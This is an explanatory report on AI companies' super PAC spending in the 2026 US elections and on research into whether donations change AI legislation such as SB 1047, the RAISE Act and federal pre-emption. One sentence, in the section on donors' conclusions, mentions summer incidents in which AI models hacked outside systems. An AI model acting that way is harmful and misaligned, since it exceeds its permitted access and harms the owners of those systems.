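Lasher's case is especially useful because he beat Bores, whom Leading the Future had spent $8.2 million to oppose. Both candidates supported the RAISE Act. On the night he won the primary, Lasher pledged to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores and disowned both camps. He also supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios.

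The two men differed more in prominence than in policy, since both supported the bill but Bores led the push for it. Kovacevich described Leading the Future's message as a warning to anyone who leads an effort to regulate AI without the industry's input. A legislator could heed that warning by leaving others to write AI bills, and still vote for all of them. Researchers who looked only at candidates' stated positions would miss this effect.

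In Utah, Fiefia responded to pressure from the Trump administration by talking about it. He criticized AI super PACs and wealthy technology donors during his campaign, and won his state Senate race in June. "The chamber may change, but the issues and my focus won't," he said. His case shows that a Republican can win after a fight with the administration over AI rules, but it doesn't show that he would have won against $8 million in attack ads.

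Donalds comes closest to having changed his position, but he moved away from what his backers wanted. While running for governor of Florida with Leading the Future's support, he announced federal legislation on data centers. According to Jenkins, he also signaled support for Governor Ron DeSantis's proposed AI bill of rights, which had failed to pass. Public First also ran ads for Donalds, citing his apparent opposition to federal pre-emption.

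Without a clear statement from before Leading the Future pledged $5 million, there is no way to tell whether Donalds changed his mind. But the pledge evidently did not stop him from supporting some regulation. He also had his own reason to oppose pre-emption, which would take power away from the office he was seeking.

These cases probably make candidates look braver than they are, because politicians are much more likely to talk about defying a threat than about giving in to one.

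### What the advertisements said

One early ad against Bores did discuss AI, warning that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation," according to Michigan Public.

By February 2026 the network was attacking Bores over immigration. He used to work for Palantir, which supplies Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency whose operations had angered many New York Democrats. Wright's *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations* describes an ad in which the narrator said, "ICE is powered by Bores' tech." Bores had quit Palantir over its ICE contracts, and the company's co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of the network's backers.

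In Texas, the network's Republican arm ran an ad promoting Chris Gober as a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior." The ad came closest to mentioning AI when it cited his support for investing in technology to "defeat China," The Texas Tribune reported. Leading the Future therefore appealed to Manhattan voters' anger at Trump's immigration policy and to Texas voters' loyalty to him, in both cases to elect a Congress that would favor lighter AI rules.

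The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, had collected more than 175 ads from AI super PACs by August. Its researchers told Jenkins that most did not discuss or highlight AI as a campaign issue. The group's *Elections 2026* (2026) acknowledges that it cannot catalog every digital ad. But a Los Angeles Times story syndicated by ArcaMax in June also found that both networks had largely avoided mentioning AI in their ads.

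Leading the Future and Public First probably both avoided the subject of AI because few voters choose a candidate over it. If AI ranks 29th among 39 issues, as Blue Rose Research found, a 30-second ad about immigration will probably win more votes than one about AI, whichever side is paying. Leading the Future may also have known that its position was unpopular, but that doesn't explain why Public First, whose position polls well, avoided the subject too.

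Leading the Future was more willing to discuss AI with policymakers. Its non-profit arm argued in ads that lawmakers should protect children, jobs and intellectual property by passing AI standards that would let American companies win, according to Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. After Bores lost, Vlasto called for a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails." The network's opponents describe their own aims in similar terms, which suggests that neither side saw an advantage in openly opposing regulation.

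Ads that never mention AI cannot change many voters' minds about it, but they can still influence politicians, who know who paid for them and why. A House member watching an ad about Bores and ICE would have understood that its funders were targeting Bores because of the RAISE Act.

### Whether the spending raised the issue

Bores thought the money spent on his race had made AI a more prominent issue, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of his comments to The Intercept. He also told Jenkins the race had shown that a seemingly minor issue was "actually at the forefront" of politics. Since most of the ads were about other subjects, any effect probably came from news coverage of the spending.

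Before the vote, Bores had described the stakes differently. In *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* (2026), he presented the race as a signal to every other politician about whether anyone could limit AI. By that standard, his defeat should have discouraged them. He had an obvious reason to emphasize the threat while he was asking for votes, and to emphasize the attention after he lost.

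Axios concluded from the June primaries that challenging the industry did not hurt candidates politically, a view similar to the one Bores later expressed. The evidence is limited to a few candidates, but Lasher and Fiefia both won after supporting AI rules. It is less clear that the spending made AI more important to voters nationwide, because AI's effects on jobs and electricity bills were also in the news.

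### How voters react to AI money

Guardrails Alliance, which has an interest in the results, commissioned a survey of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew had received help from an AI super PAC, Bot Mutiny reported.

*AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a quarter of respondents said they would switch parties to vote for someone who took a strong stance against AI companies and data centers. The group's political director, Charles Blaettler, said AI super PACs were more toxic to voters than Wall Street, cryptocurrency or the pro-Israel lobbying group AIPAC.

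"Less likely" is a weak measure because it doesn't show the size of the change. A loyal Republican who goes from certain to almost certain to vote Republican counts the same as one who decides to vote for a Democrat. Respondents also learn about the money from the question, while real voters see an ad from a group called "American Mission" and may never learn who funds it.

The answers about switching parties are easier to compare with an election. If a Republican led by 55% to 45% and a quarter of the Republican's supporters switched because the Democrat took a strong stance against AI companies, the Democrat would win by about 59% to 41%. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews attacked Darline Graham over data centers and won by just over four points, in a year when the country moved toward the Democrats. In practice, probably far fewer than a quarter of voters switch over AI.

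A more informative Politico poll, published in May 2026, asked people to choose between hypothetical candidates backed by different interest groups. Respondents were more likely to support candidates whose backers wanted strict AI regulation than those whose backers wanted looser rules, according to Political Bytes (2026). This suggests that voters care what the money is for, not just whether it is connected to AI.

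The result should only partly reassure candidates whom Public First supports, because voters might react differently if they learned of Anthropic's donations to the network's non-profit. Bores's opponents used that connection against him.

Other polls measured support for regulation rather than reactions to money. For *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, the AI Policy Institute polled likely voters in ten House districts and eight states in February 2026. The state poll included 3,969 people. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, reports that most Americans supported strong regulation and penalties for AI companies that cause harm. Its survey of almost 6,200 people focused on six states, five of which lean Republican.

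Given public opinion on AI, a candidate who supports AI rules has little to fear from voters learning of that support. The greater danger is an attack on an unrelated subject, like the ads about Bores and ICE. Polls about AI cannot measure how much candidates worry about such attacks.

### Returned donations and attacks on industry money

By February 2026, Democrats in several states were returning donations linked to Palantir, according to the Maxwell School's *Ekbia Weighs In on the Rise in Election-Related Activities* (2026). This shows that a technology company's money can become a liability, but it is weak evidence about AI policy, because Palantir was under scrutiny for its work with ICE. A Democrat could return its executives' money over that without having any opinion on frontier models.

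Candidates cannot return a super PAC's money because it never enters their accounts. They can only disown the spending publicly, so the number of returned donations is a poor measure of how many candidates object to AI super PACs.

Some Democrats wanted to campaign against the spending. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut said his party's "best approach is to make their spending an issue," Political Bytes reported. The progressive group Demand Progress built a website, AI Money Watch, that uses federal filings to show voters which candidates Leading the Future supports, according to Common Dreams.

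Andrews's nickname for Graham, "Data Center Darline," was the most memorable attack of this kind. But the nickname was about data centers, not campaign money, so Andrews could have used it even if the network had never entered the race.

### Anger over data centers

Data centers worry people for reasons unrelated to election spending, including their water and electricity use. On election day, voters rejected data centers in local ballot measures. Those measures were about construction rather than candidates, so the results are good evidence that the anger did not depend on which politicians the AI networks supported.

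Candidates who campaigned against data centers did not always win. Axios reported that Karianne Lisonbee tried to make Representative Blake Moore's position on the proposed Stratos data center project a central issue in a Republican House primary in Utah. Moore, who won, did not directly oppose the project. He said data centers were important to national security and that local communities should have a say in how the project used water.

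To help separate the two causes, researchers could compare districts where a company proposed a data center but AI super PACs spent nothing with districts where the super PACs spent money but no company proposed a data center. If candidates became more critical of AI companies only in the first group, the likelier cause would be data centers; if only in the second, it would be the spending. Until someone makes this comparison, data centers are the better-supported explanation for most of the hostility, because they affect people who have never heard of Leading the Future.

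### What the donors concluded

In an interview that Politico published on October 5, 2026, Sam Altman said putting AI money into midterm campaigns was clearly not working. He did not think it would improve people's opinion of the technology, and said the industry should address the problems that worried them, according to ИноСМИ's Russian translation, *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026).

Altman was talking about public opinion. A network can fail to make AI popular and still discourage a legislator from writing a bill, so his remark does not show whether the threats worked. He also had a reason to distance OpenAI from Leading the Future after months of bad publicity.

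Other donors were also becoming cautious. *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* (Dayen, 2026) reported that even the industry's richest leaders were holding back because their money might hurt candidates more than it helped. A spokesperson for Public First, a rival of Leading the Future, told The Intercept that Leading the Future's "biggest backers are walking away." Greg Brockman had indeed backed out of a second gift.

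By then, OpenAI's lobbyists were increasingly joining Anthropic in supporting new safety requirements, according to the translated interview. Political backlash may have contributed to this shift, but so may the incidents that summer in which AI models hacked outside systems. Both companies called for stricter rules after those incidents.

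## Whether donations changed AI legislation

No published study appears to have tested whether donations from AI companies or their employees changed votes on AI bills, who sponsored them or how they were worded. Researchers studying other industries have found that donations can help people get meetings with officials, but have usually found no effect on votes. The histories of the main AI bills contain better evidence of influence by lobbyists, governors and party politicians than by campaign donors.

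### Lobbying and donations

When OpenAI's lobbyists support a safety requirement, they try to persuade legislators to put specific language into law, and OpenAI pays them from its own funds. Employees who donate give to election campaigns and decide for themselves where the money goes. Spending on lobbying and donations often rises at the same time, so anyone who looks only at donations may credit them with results that lobbyists achieved.

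Eleven large technology companies spent $20 million on federal lobbying in the first three months of 2026, as Munis (2026) reported in *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress*.

| Company | January–March 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | About $8 million | $7.1 million |
| Alphabet | About $3.7 million | $4.13 million |
| Anthropic | $360,000 | $1.56 million |
| OpenAI | $560,000 | $1.02 million |

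Together with Microsoft and Nvidia, these four companies employed 307 lobbyists, more than one for every two members of Congress. Meta spent more on lobbying in those three months than Anthropic's employees had given to AI-related candidates and committees by October.

In July 2026, Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries* page listed a total of more than $207 million in donations from the AI industry to 851 federal recipients in the 2026 election cycle. Much of that money was probably not about AI rules, since it included $42 million for Donald Trump and $23.8 million for the cryptocurrency super PAC network Fairshake.

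Some published totals combine donations with other payments. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Embraces Trump* says the industry spent at least $653 million to win favor with Trump and Republicans. The sum includes legal settlements and Amazon's payment for a documentary about Melania Trump. More than half came from Elon Musk and his companies.

Lobbyists can also be much more specific than donors. In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic supported competing bills in early 2026. The bill OpenAI supported would have shielded frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in damage. The bill Anthropic supported would have required developers to publish safety plans, and would have set up a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. A lobbyist can ask a legislator to change one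 of those numbers, which a $3,500 donation to the same legislator can't do by itself.

### Why donations rarely predict votes

Political donations are surprisingly small if their purpose is to buy laws. In 2000, defense contractors and people associated with them gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties, while the government spent about $134 billion on defense contracts. The economist Gordon Tullock pointed out this kind of mismatch in 1972, and Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) tried to explain it in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* If small donations reliably secured such large sums, companies should have given much more. But only 4% of PAC contributions to congressional candidates were at or near the legal limit, and 40% of Fortune 500 companies had no PAC.

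Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed nearly 40 studies of PAC contributions and votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of the tests, contributions either had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor's position. The remaining results are hard to interpret because donors favor politicians who already agree with them. For example, a sugar company's PAC may give to a member who represents a sugar-growing district and would have voted for sugar subsidies anyway.

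To show how much this matters, the researchers did their own analysis of the House from 1978 to 1994. They used scores from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, which rated members from 0 to 100 by how often their votes matched its positions. The table shows the change in a member's score associated with extra contributions, calculated from the study's regression results.

| What the comparison holds constant | $60,000 more from corporate PACs | $50,000 more from labor PACs |
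|---|---|---|
| Party, region and the district's voting record | +1.9 points | −5.7 points |
| Party and the district itself | +0.4 points | −2.2 points |
| The individual legislator | +0.1 points | −0.7 points |

The last row compares the same legislators in different years. When a member received more business money than before, their votes hardly changed, and the small differences could easily be chance. Replacing a Democrat with a Republican raised the score by more than 30 points.

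The researchers concluded that most people give because they enjoy taking part in politics, much as they might give to a charity. That explanation fits an engineer who sends Alex Bores $3,500 better than it fits an investor who gives a super PAC $25 million. The average PAC gift in 2000 was $1,700, not far below the roughly $2,400 that AnthroPAC gave each of its candidates. The study therefore applies better to AnthroPAC than to an $8.2 million advertising campaign, a kind of spending that was rare at the time.

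### Whether donors get meetings

Donations may help at an earlier stage, by getting a donor's argument heard. Kalla and Broockman tested this in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016) with CREDO Action, a liberal group that wanted House members to cosponsor a bill banning a chemical.

1. In each of 191 districts, the group found about a dozen members who had donated to political campaigns and were willing to attend a meeting.
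2. The researchers sorted the House offices into groups of three with similar politics, and chose one from each group at random.
3. The chosen offices received an email asking them to meet "active political donors." The others received the same email about "concerned constituents."
4. The researchers recorded the most senior person each office offered.

| Most senior person offered | Described as donors | Described as constituents |
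|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress or chief of staff | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| Any senior official | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| Anyone at all | 51.6% | 56.7% |

Donors did not get more meetings, but they met more important people. The wording of the email was assigned at random, so the offices' existing sympathies cannot explain the difference. The numbers are small, though, as the top row compares eight of 64 offices with three of 127.

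The emails did not say that the donors had given to the member they wanted to meet. If offices respond to donors in general, an Anthropic engineer who gave to Bores might also get a better hearing from another member of the House. Only nine members cosponsored the bill during the study, too few to show what the meetings achieved, and the share who cosponsored was the same in both groups.

In another field experiment, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent public-records requests to cities in five states and found no evidence that donors had greater access (*Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*). However, cities are legally required to answer such requests, while a member of Congress can turn down a meeting for any reason.

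Heads of AI companies probably need donations less than most people do to get access to officials. *Anthropic launching 'presidential engagement' effort ahead of 2028 election* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined other technology leaders at the White House in September 2026 and signed an accord on self-regulation. Six months earlier, the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply chain risk." The government had reasons to talk to Amodei that were unrelated to campaign money.

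The influence of donations may become harder to separate from other kinds of influence. Anthropic is hiring someone to offer AI policy briefings to presidential candidates in both parties, and the new hire's team will also run the company's political funding.

### Whether companies profit

Researchers can also look for influence by testing whether a company becomes more valuable when a politician it funded wins. Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch did this in a 2020 study that they summarized for the Cato Institute. They used data on nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 companies over more than three decades.

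Large, successful companies give to many winners, so comparing donors with non-donors would be misleading. The researchers instead looked at very close elections in which a company had supported only one candidate. Luck largely decides who wins these elections. If winners repay their donors, the company's share price should rise more when its candidate narrowly wins than when its candidate narrowly loses.

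The researchers found almost no difference. A second test, which followed betting odds during uncertain Senate campaigns, gave nearly the same result. They could rule out an average gain of more than 0.3% of a company's value when one more politician it had funded held office.

However, 0.3% of a company worth $1 trillion is $3 billion. Although the study rules out enormous returns, a $5,000 PAC gift could still easily repay itself. The method also requires a share price, which Anthropic did not have during the 2026 campaign. And it measures the average value of a single politician, while federal pre-emption would depend on hundreds.

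### Stronger evidence of influence

Donations may affect details of legislation that few people notice more than they affect final votes. *Buying Amendments?* (McKay, 2019) compared health reform legislation with the written requests that nearly 900 groups sent to the Senate Finance Committee in 2009. Groups that gave more to senators were more likely to get what they asked for, especially in the amendments that senators proposed in committee.

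McKay argues that contributions matter most when one legislator can deliver a private benefit without attracting criticism. McKay's *The Effect of Lobbyist Fundraising on Legislators* found that lobbyists who hosted fundraisers for committee members were four times as likely as other lobbyists to see their requests introduced as amendments. Those lobbyists may already have been close to the senators, which would explain both the fundraisers and the amendments.

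The University of Exeter's *New research shows “stunning influence” of health lobbyists over US politicians* reports that most of the amendments never became part of the bill, and that contributions had a greater effect when legislators had no strong preference. AI is a new subject, and many legislators have not yet formed firm views on it, so they may be easier to influence on AI than on taxes or abortion.

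By McKay's reasoning, donations are unlikely to affect a governor's veto or a vote on pre-emption, because both attract a lot of attention and affect a whole industry. Donations are more likely to affect whether a bill's definitions exempt one company's models.

Very large donors may also have more influence than the older research suggests. *Mega-Donors and Representation of the Wealthy in the Wake of Citizens United* (Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Xu, 2025) reports that the top 1% of donors gave an average of 7.4% of campaign money before courts allowed unlimited gifts to super PACs, and 22.7% in 2018.

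The researchers matched legislators' votes with a national survey that asked people how they would vote on the same bills. After 2010, legislators agreed with people in the three highest income groups 2.1 percentage points more often, and with people in the three lowest groups 4.2 points less often. The change was larger among legislators who relied more on top donors.

Legislators who favor the wealthy might simply attract wealthy donors, so the researchers looked at what happened when major donors died. A donor's death takes money away from the politicians they funded for a reason unrelated to how those politicians vote. The link between large donations and votes remained, which is the best evidence here that money changes what legislators do.

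The implications for AI are less clear. The effect was strongest on taxes and spending, where wealthy people tend to agree with each other, but they disagree about AI rules. At least two Anthropic employees gave more in 2026 than the $610,705 average for the study's top 0.1% of donors after 2010. If donations that large influence legislators, they could lead to either stricter or looser AI rules.

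### Studies of technology money

The study that comes closest to covering AI donations is about cryptocurrency. *Move Fast and Break Everything* (Ferguson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined how 212 House Democrats voted on two industry-backed bills in 2025. Of these, 102 voted for the Genius Act, which regulated stablecoins (digital tokens designed to keep a steady value), and 78 voted for the Clarity Act, which set rules for the wider cryptocurrency market.

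The researchers counted direct contributions and super PAC spending together, and took account of each member's ideology and some features of their district. Every extra $1,000 went with a 0.2% increase in the odds of voting for the Genius Act. Odds are the chance of a yes vote divided by the chance of a no vote. For a member who was equally likely to vote either way, the estimate works out as follows:

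| Cryptocurrency money | Chance of a yes vote |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| $10,000 | 50.5% |
| $100,000 | 55% |

More than half of the Democrats had received less than $10,000, so the money barely changed the prediction for most of them. For the Clarity Act, the association was half as large and just missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

Even the larger figure does not show that money caused any votes, because the industry had good reason to fund Democrats who already liked cryptocurrency. Adjusting for ideology only partly solves this problem. In an earlier study of banking rules, some of the same researchers addressed it better by tracking which Democrats who had voted for the Dodd-Frank reforms later voted to weaken them. Each additional $100,000 from the financial industry raised the odds of switching by 13.9%.

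One of the researchers, Paul Jorgensen, told The Texas Tribune that the AI super PACs' approach "will certainly have an effect on how members of Congress vote." His results on cryptocurrency do not support that much certainty.

An equivalent study of AI would need a vote on which legislators disagreed. The Senate's best-known AI vote, on the 2025 moratorium, was 99 to 1, so there is almost no disagreement for donations to explain. State legislatures provide more data. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 1,700 individual votes on AI bills from 2019 to 2022. Democrats and liberals were more likely to support consumer protections, and voting became more partisan over time. Any study of AI donations would have to separate their effect from this growing party divide.

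### Dates of the money and the bills

| Date | Donations and election spending | Legislation |
|---|---|---|
| August–September 2024 | None of the main AI super PACs exists yet | California legislators amend and pass SB 1047; Newsom vetoes it |
| October 2024 | Sam Altman gives $3,300 each to Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn | |
| June–July 2025 | | New York legislators pass the RAISE Act; the Senate removes the moratorium on state AI laws |
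| August–September 2025 | Leading the Future registers with the FEC | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| October–November 2025 | Bores and Scott Wiener start raising money for Congress; Leading the Future names Bores as a target | |
| December 2025 | | Trump signs an order against state AI laws; Hochul signs a weaker RAISE Act |
| February–July 2026 | Anthropic gives Public First Action $40 million; the main super PACs spend at least $44 million by the end of June | The White House publishes a framework for federal AI law; members of Congress draft bills |

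### SB 1047 and SB 53

SB 1047 changed most in August 2024, a few weeks after Anthropic wrote to the California legislature asking for amendments. Legislators dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and limited the state's power to sue before harm occurred, both of which Anthropic had requested. This is good evidence that lobbying changed the bill, and lobbying is enough to explain these changes without donations.

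Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, despite the letter from AI companies' staff supporting it. In his veto message, he objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone was using them in risky settings. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill, as had Nancy Pelosi, the most powerful Democrat in the state's congressional delegation. Newsom may have found their arguments persuasive, worried about driving away an important industry, or both.

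Past gifts to Newsom's campaigns for state office could also have mattered, and federal records would not include them. But the AI networks of 2026 could not have influenced the veto, because they did not yet exist.

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he asked a group of experts to recommend an alternative. Their report, published in June 2025, emphasized transparency, and Wiener built much of SB 53 around it. The new law followed months of discussions with Meta, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, from the UC Davis Graduate School of Management. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

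Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, the month after Leading the Future registered. Any pressure he felt from the network's arrival did not lead him to veto the bill, as he had vetoed SB 1047. AI employees who gave to Wiener's congressional campaign were rewarding work he had already done. He entered that race in October, too late for their gifts to affect either bill.

### The RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Hochul did not sign it until December. In between, Bores began collecting donations from AI companies' staff, and Leading the Future announced that it would try to defeat him. Hochul then negotiated a version that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

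Leading the Future threatened Bores, who wanted to keep the stronger version of the bill, and not Hochul, who demanded the changes. The order of events is still consistent with the threat having weakened the bill, but Hochul had other reasons to want the changes. Companies had lobbied for a lighter law, and California had just provided a model that large developers could already follow. Trump also issued his order against state AI laws on December 11, shortly before she signed.

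The employees who donated to Bores did not get the law they probably wanted. Their donations helped his campaign for Congress but gave him no obvious leverage over Governor Hochul, who could veto the bill. Records of donations to Hochul from AI executives and investors would be more relevant, but nobody appears to have published an analysis comparing when those donations were made with when the bill was negotiated.

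### Federal pre-emption

Altman gave equal amounts to Cruz and Blackburn in October 2024. In 2025 Cruz championed the moratorium on state AI laws, while Blackburn led the effort to remove it. Because the gifts were equal, they cannot explain why the two took opposite sides.

Blackburn said the moratorium could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives," as quoted by the Cato Institute. She wanted Congress to pass protections for children and for online privacy before it blocked state laws. Tennessee's music industry, which wanted protection from AI imitations of its artists, gave her another reason to oppose the moratorium.

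Altman also gave the legal maximum in 2025 to Thom Tillis, the only senator who voted to keep the moratorium, and to Brett Guthrie, who supported it in the House. The Brennan Center does not say whether he gave before or after the vote, and he may have chosen politicians who already agreed with him. The moratorium failed even though OpenAI spent more than $1.7 million on federal lobbying in the first half of the year, hundreds of times as much as these gifts.

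Supporters of pre-emption tried again in December 2025, but Congress left it out of the annual defense bill, according to the Institute for Family Studies (2026). Trump then signed an executive order meant to discourage state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House published a framework for Congress to follow. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the industry still needed federal legislation.

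Claypool's *Robo-Trump* connects the push for pre-emption with the technology industry's spending. The most plausible link is Trump's appointment of David Sacks, a venture capitalist, as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Before that, Sacks had given $400,000 to super PACs supporting Trump and hosted a $12 million fundraiser for him, according to Public Citizen. Three days before the order, Sacks publicly argued for "One Rulebook for AI". His fundraising may have helped him get the job, though he also had close ties to Vice President JD Vance.

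Other gifts to Trump are weaker evidence of influence. Altman's company Tools for Humanity gave $5 million a week before the inauguration, and Trump repealed Biden's AI order on his first day in office. But the Republican platform had already promised the repeal six months before the gift.

By July 2026, AI executives were betting that election spending would influence the bills Congress was drafting, CNBC reported. That month Public First Action announced $15 million to support a dozen Republicans who favored "AI security and accountability," according to Jenkins. No pre-emption bill had become law by the November elections.

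In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had written and been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already under discussion, and that it would override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it. Many of the company's employees had donated to politicians who had written state laws, so their donations are a poor guide to what Anthropic's lobbyists will request.

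### State donations while bills are pending

Beale reported in late October 2026 that Anthropic's employees gave more than $64,000 to candidates and committees in Massachusetts while legislators there were considering new AI safety rules. Massachusetts limits each person's donations to a candidate to $1,000 a year, so if all the money had gone to candidates, it would have taken at least 64 donations.

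The state was about to elect its entire legislature, which could explain the suspicious-looking timing of the donations. People usually donate before elections, whether or not a bill on their industry is pending. The donations would be stronger evidence of an attempt to influence the rules if they had gone mainly to members of the committees handling those rules, especially members in safe seats. To show that the attempt worked, a researcher would also need to find recipients who changed their positions after receiving the money.

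Texas will provide a better test because the donations came before the votes. Data center developers have given millions of dollars in the state while officials prepare policies for the 2027 legislative session, according to E&E News' *Tech cash flows to Texas lawmakers debating data centers* (2026). Researchers can record what recipients said about data centers in 2026 and compare it with how they vote in 2027.

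Most bills fail even when no one spends money against them, so the failure of an AI bill does not by itself show that the industry defeated it. States enacted only 136 of the 1,136 AI-related bills introduced in 2025, and just 26 of the new laws directly regulated AI companies, according to the Institute for Family Studies.

PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation* attributes new state restrictions on AI to public anxiety and election-year pressure. Legislators who pass stricter rules after receiving money from Anthropic's employees may therefore be responding to voters rather than to the donations.

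### The cryptocurrency comparison

Cryptocurrency companies began spending heavily on elections before AI companies did, and Congress has since voted on their two main bills.

| | Genius Act | Clarity Act |
|---|---|---|
| Result in the Senate | Passed in June 2025 | Fell short of the 60 votes needed to advance in September 2026 |
| Election money | More than $197 million from the industry in the 2024 cycle | $204.3 million raised by Fairshake alone for the 2026 cycle by the middle of the year |

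The Genius Act is the cryptocurrency industry's best evidence that its money influenced legislation. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, voted for it after receiving $10 million in support from a cryptocurrency committee, according to Fortune (2025). The Senate's top two Democrats, Chuck Schumer and Dick Durbin, had voted against advancing the bill in May, which The Nation (2025) saw as a sign of how completely the bill depended on industry money. But Trump and most Republicans also supported the bill, and some Democrats thought that stablecoins needed rules.

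The crypto industry made sure senators knew about its reserves as they took up the Clarity Act. According to FinTech Weekly, Fairshake announced that it had $193 million on January 28, 2026, the day before a Senate committee considered the bill. The network's spending had already helped several senators working on the bill. One of them, Bernie Moreno of Ohio, received more than $40 million in support in 2024, according to the Washington Examiner's *Crypto industry spent tens of millions influencing now-delayed cryptocurrency regulations*.

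No Democrat voted to advance the bill, according to White (2026) in *Issue 110*. Slotkin had supported the Genius Act, but the same $10 million did not secure her vote on this bill. Kirsten Gillibrand, a longtime ally of the industry, voted against the bill a day after urging other Democrats to support it.

White, a critic of the industry, describes several causes. A financial disclosure showed that Trump had made $1.4 billion from cryptocurrency, and Democrats demanded stronger limits on officials' holdings than Republicans would accept. Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, had withdrawn its support for the bill in January, which delayed it for months and pushed the vote closer to the midterms. Republicans Josh Hawley and Jerry Moran opposed it because farmers feared that stablecoins would draw deposits out of the local banks that lend to them.

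Campaign money may have helped the Clarity Act get as far as it did, since 78 House Democrats voted for it. But the money could not overcome a partisan dispute about the president's finances a few weeks before an election. Like the Clarity Act, a bill to override state AI laws would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, and Leading the Future has less money than Fairshake to help pass one, even by its own count of more than $140 million.
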